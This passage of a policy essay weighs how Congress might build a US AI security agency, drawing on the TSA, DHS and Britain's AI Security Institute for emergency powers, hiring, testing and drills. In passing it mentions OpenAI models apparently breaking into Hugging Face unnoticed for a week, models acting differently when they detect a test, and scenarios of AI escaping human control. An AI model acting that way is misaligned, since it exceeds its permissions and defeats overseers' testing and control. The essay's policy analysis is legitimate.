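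ControlAI advises against giving the job to the Defense Department or the intelligence agencies, because legal limits on their dealings with Americans would make it hard for them to work with American companies. Leicht and Phillips-Robins add that these agencies prefer secrecy and central control, and think security agencies could end up with the job by default if an emergency came before any civilian agency was ready.

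### Emergency powers with an end date

ATSA let the TSA issue emergency rules without public comment, subject to review by a board of senior officials, and the agency has used that power to renew its railway orders year after year. An AI agency would also need to act quickly. Congress could require it to get a court's approval first, as Anthropic's leaked bill would, or let it act at once and face review afterwards, as Lieu's bill would. The second option is safer when an AI system is causing more harm every hour.

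The June export order had almost no formal check. According to S&P Global (2026), the Commerce official in charge of export controls told a House committee that no other agency had reviewed the order or was required to. The order lasted only 18 days, so it would have ended before a review was due under the 30-day limit that ATSA set for the TSA's board. An AI agency's orders would therefore need to be reviewed within days.

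For example, the head of the agency could issue an order at once, but it would lapse after seven days unless a board confirmed it, and after 30 days unless the board renewed it. After two renewals, the agency would have to adopt an ordinary rule or go to court. The exact numbers matter less than making the order end by default. The TSA's experience also suggests that the board should include some members from outside the executive branch, such as retired judges and technical experts with security clearances. A default end date could put a dangerous system back online if the board failed to meet, so the law should let members vote remotely and name substitutes.

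The agency should also have to publish its reasons, leaving out classified details. Just Security complains that private orders to single companies leave the industry and the public uninformed about the threat. The letter that partly lifted the June order said Anthropic had promised to work with the government on "protocols and standards" but did not elaborate, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). If promises like this aren't disclosed, outsiders can't tell whether a company fixed the danger or just negotiated well. It would be another bad sign if the agency restricted one company's model while rivals' models had the same weakness, as Anthropic said they did in June.

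### Deadlines and a 500-person agency

The TSA met its deadline for screeners, whom it could train in under three weeks, but missed its deadline for baggage-screening machines. An AI law should set deadlines only for work that can be done with the people and tools available.

Suppose Congress gives an AI security agency one year to hire 500 people. The TSA had about 28 applicants for every person who accepted a job, so at that rate the new agency would need about 14,000 applicants. About 3,400 would qualify for assessment, 2,700 would complete it and 1,050 would pass. The TSA put about half of those who passed into a reserve, so an agency that hired everyone who passed would need only about 6,600 applicants.

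Attracting that many is realistic. *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, by Salvador, Crovitz and Mahmood, reports that the U.S. Tech Force, a federal program that places technical staff in agencies for one or two years, drew more than 35,000 expressions of interest in its first month. The program takes people in groups of 1,000, so that was more than 35 for each place, although expressing interest is easier than applying.

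The harder problem is that few applicants could do the work. Suppose 300 of the 500 are lawyers, investigators and support staff, whom the government knows how to hire, and 200 are evaluators who test AI models. The TSA could hire screeners with no experience, but evaluators need years of experience with AI systems. The agency would have to hire people who already had that experience, many of them from the companies it would oversee. If one applicant in 100 were both qualified and willing, the agency would need 20,000 applicants to hire 200 evaluators. At one in 500, it would need 100,000. Wider advertising would mostly attract more people who could not do the job.

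Pay would also make it harder for the agency to recruit. The TSA offered screeners almost twice what many had earned before, but ordinary federal salaries stop at $195,200, and Salvador and colleagues put the median for software engineers in the AI industry above $500,000. Recruits may also have to sell most of their shares in technology companies. Congress and the personnel office can loosen some of these limits. Outside experts can already work for the government for up to 130 days a year without leaving their jobs, and the personnel office can approve higher pay for critical posts. Salvador and colleagues also suggest letting each agency hire up to 20 AI experts outside the normal pay and hiring rules. That would help a small office but cover only a tenth of the evaluators in this example.

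### What Britain built without an attack

The United Kingdom started a similar effort in 2023, before any disaster forced it to. The government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce* announced £100 million in initial funding and a chairman who would report directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary. The taskforce was part of an existing department and followed that department's normal rules on spending and appointments.

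When Hogarth arrived in June 2023, the department employed one frontier AI researcher, who had three years of experience. Eleven weeks later the team had more than 50 years of combined experience, according to the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023), and by the end of October it had 150 (Hogarth, 2023). The taskforce got started quickly by working with outside groups that already tested models or computer security. After almost a year it had more than 30 technical researchers, according to the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024). The taskforce has since become the institute, which now has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year.

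That averages about 35 technical hires a year, so an American agency that wanted 200 evaluators in its first year would have to hire almost six times as fast. An attack would bring money and volunteers that Britain did not have, but it would not train more evaluators. According to Computer Weekly, Hogarth found it hardest to persuade leading researchers to join, and his team could not compete on pay. At Britain's spending per technical employee, 200 evaluators would cost about $175 million a year, although the British budget also covers grants and other staff. CNAS lists recommended budgets for CAISI of $59 million to $100 million.

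A smaller agency could still be useful. Britain's AI Security Institute has tested more than 30 advanced models, according to the country's technology department, DSIT. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that the institute was the only government body outside the United States with access to Mythos when Anthropic announced the model in April 2026, and that it released its findings six days later. But the institute has no regulatory power and depends on companies for access. It says it has privileged access to how developers work, while the newspaper says its researchers do not learn how the leading models are trained. Both could be true if companies share their safety methods but not their training methods.

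A first-year target of 30 to 50 evaluators would therefore be ambitious but plausible. Congress should be even more careful with deadlines for the tests. CNAS says that making AI systems reliably follow human intentions still requires new scientific discoveries, and the British institute is studying whether models behave differently when they detect a test. If the agency had to certify by a fixed date that a model could not escape control, it would probably settle for a weak method, as happened when ATSA allowed bag matching. The first sign of trouble would be that the agency counted filled posts but could not say how many of its evaluators had run a test on their own.

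### Planning measurement before launch

Nobody published a test that compared federal screeners with the people they replaced. An AI security agency could avoid this gap if CAISI's existing testers ran a fixed set of tests first and the new agency then repeated them on the same models.

An independent team could also plant weaknesses in test models and see how many the agency found. If the agency found 80 out of 100, its true detection rate would probably be about 70 to 90 percent. The inspector general should choose the weaknesses and report easy and hard ones separately, so that the mix of tests doesn't distort the result, as it did at the FAA. These lessons come from aviation, where testers hid guns in bags, and planting a realistic weakness in an AI model may be harder.

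The agency would also need to measure how quickly it responds. OpenAI apparently did not know for about a week that its models had broken into Hugging Face. Drills could record how long a company takes to notice an incident, how long the right official takes to hear of it, and how long an order takes to go into effect. RAND, a research organization, already runs exercises where participants play senior officials advising the president during an AI crisis. CNAS's *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025) recommends regular exercises that include companies, and a review after each real incident.

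Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, propose a broader check. They would list the actions a government might have to take in an AI crisis, such as cutting off a system's computing power. Raters would then judge, across many scenarios, whether each action would help, whether officials could carry it out in time and whether anything else could replace it.

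In a pilot, the team judged that governments could not use most of these capabilities in time without preparing first. Scenarios in which humans lost control of an AI system were among the worst. One needed 12 of the 13 capabilities rated, so a single gap could make the response fail. Cyberattacks and biological threats looked more manageable because existing institutions could handle part of the work. The evidence is thin, since the team rated only 13 of 65 capabilities and no more than two people rated each one. But a government could use the method to find gaps before opening an agency, then repeat it a year later to see whether the agency had closed any.

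### Putting off a merger

After an attack, someone would probably suggest combining CAISI, parts of CISA and the NSA, and the Energy Department's testers. The DHS merger took years of managers' time and did not produce common financial or personnel systems, so an AI agency should probably not attempt a similar merger while it is still hiring.

One alternative is a small coordinating office. Wasil's *Not Just (Computer) Viruses* models it on the Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy, which Congress created within the Executive Office of the President. That office advises the president, runs drills and clarifies which agency does what. Wasil acknowledges that scientists understand pathogens much better than they understand advanced AI. An AI office created by statute would have a firmer legal basis than Tom Ridge's office had in 2001, but it would still depend on the president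 to settle disputes between departments.

A commission could study the larger reorganization in the meantime. In *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue*, Baird (2026) proposes that a commission issue its first report within six months, before Congress designs a permanent system. She would immediately require both independent reviewers inside companies and government safety reviews. Her model is a task force convened in April 2002 by the Markle Foundation, which she then led. Within six months the task force had drawn up a plan for sharing intelligence, and she says agencies began to follow the plan before the 9/11 Commission adopted its ideas. She is describing her own organization's success, but it makes sense to study the problem first, and Bush did not do that before he proposed DHS.

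Six months would feel long after an attack, but Congress could grant the urgent powers first and leave the question of how to organize the agencies to the commission. A merger would be worth considering if agencies kept giving companies conflicting orders despite a written agreement to stop. One reason to stop pursuing a merger would be if the list of agencies to include grew faster than the list of problems it would solve.

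### The case against a new agency

Jen Easterly, who led CISA from 2021 to 2025, argues that the government can get ahead of AI risks without a new agency or a new law. In the Oman Observer's *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* (2026), she compares recent AI incidents to the scattered warnings before September 2001. She wants AI companies and senior security officials to meet every week, examine incidents and near misses, and write a classified assessment of the worst plausible explanation. One White House official would decide what to do next and could order more government testing. Easterly had already brought rival companies together at CISA to share threat information. CNAS also prefers existing institutions, and recommends making CAISI the lead agency on AI risks and giving it more money.

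A new agency would have to recruit from the few experts who already work for CAISI, the NSA and the Energy Department's laboratories, so it could weaken those organizations just after an attack. Its leaders would spend much of their first year on offices, payroll and security clearances. Britain had a working team in 11 weeks because it used a department that already had all three.

An agency created after one attack may also prepare mainly for a repeat of it. The TSA was responsible for all transport but spent its first year on airports. Mengesha and colleagues note that 12 of the 15 national planning scenarios used by FEMA involved terrorism, which skewed the list of capabilities that officials drew from them. After a cyberattack, Congress might create an agency staffed by hackers that was unprepared for a pathogen. A permanent agency would also give every later president a tool for punishing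 companies he or she disliked.

The broadest objection is that no national agency could control the technology. The security expert Bruce Schneier, in Schneier on Security's *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* (2026), calls export controls, shutdown requirements and pauses futile. Most of them apply in only one country and do not affect models that people run on their own computers. He also thinks any American lead is only a few months. Restrictions can also hurt defenders. When Hugging Face was under attack, it could not use OpenAI's or Anthropic's most advanced models to analyze the attack.

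Schneier is right that an American agency could do little about a foreign model that anyone can download, beyond warning people and helping them defend themselves. But a few months of lead time can be valuable. Software makers used their early access to Mythos to fix their code. American law could also apply to OpenAI, whose system broke into Hugging Face, regardless of which models were available abroad.

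The White House official in Easterly's plan could order government testing, but without a new law, a company could refuse to hand over its model and perhaps refuse to shut it down. Ridge had access to the president and still could not make departments cooperate, and private companies have even less reason to obey a coordinator.

Closing those gaps requires new powers, which Congress could give to an existing agency. The remaining argument for a separate agency is independence. If Commerce withheld test results or overruled its testers to protect American companies, it would repeat the FAA's conflict of interest, and a separate agency would be justified despite the drawbacks. Until then, a larger CAISI with its own legal powers would probably be the better choice, because it could start work with its existing staff.
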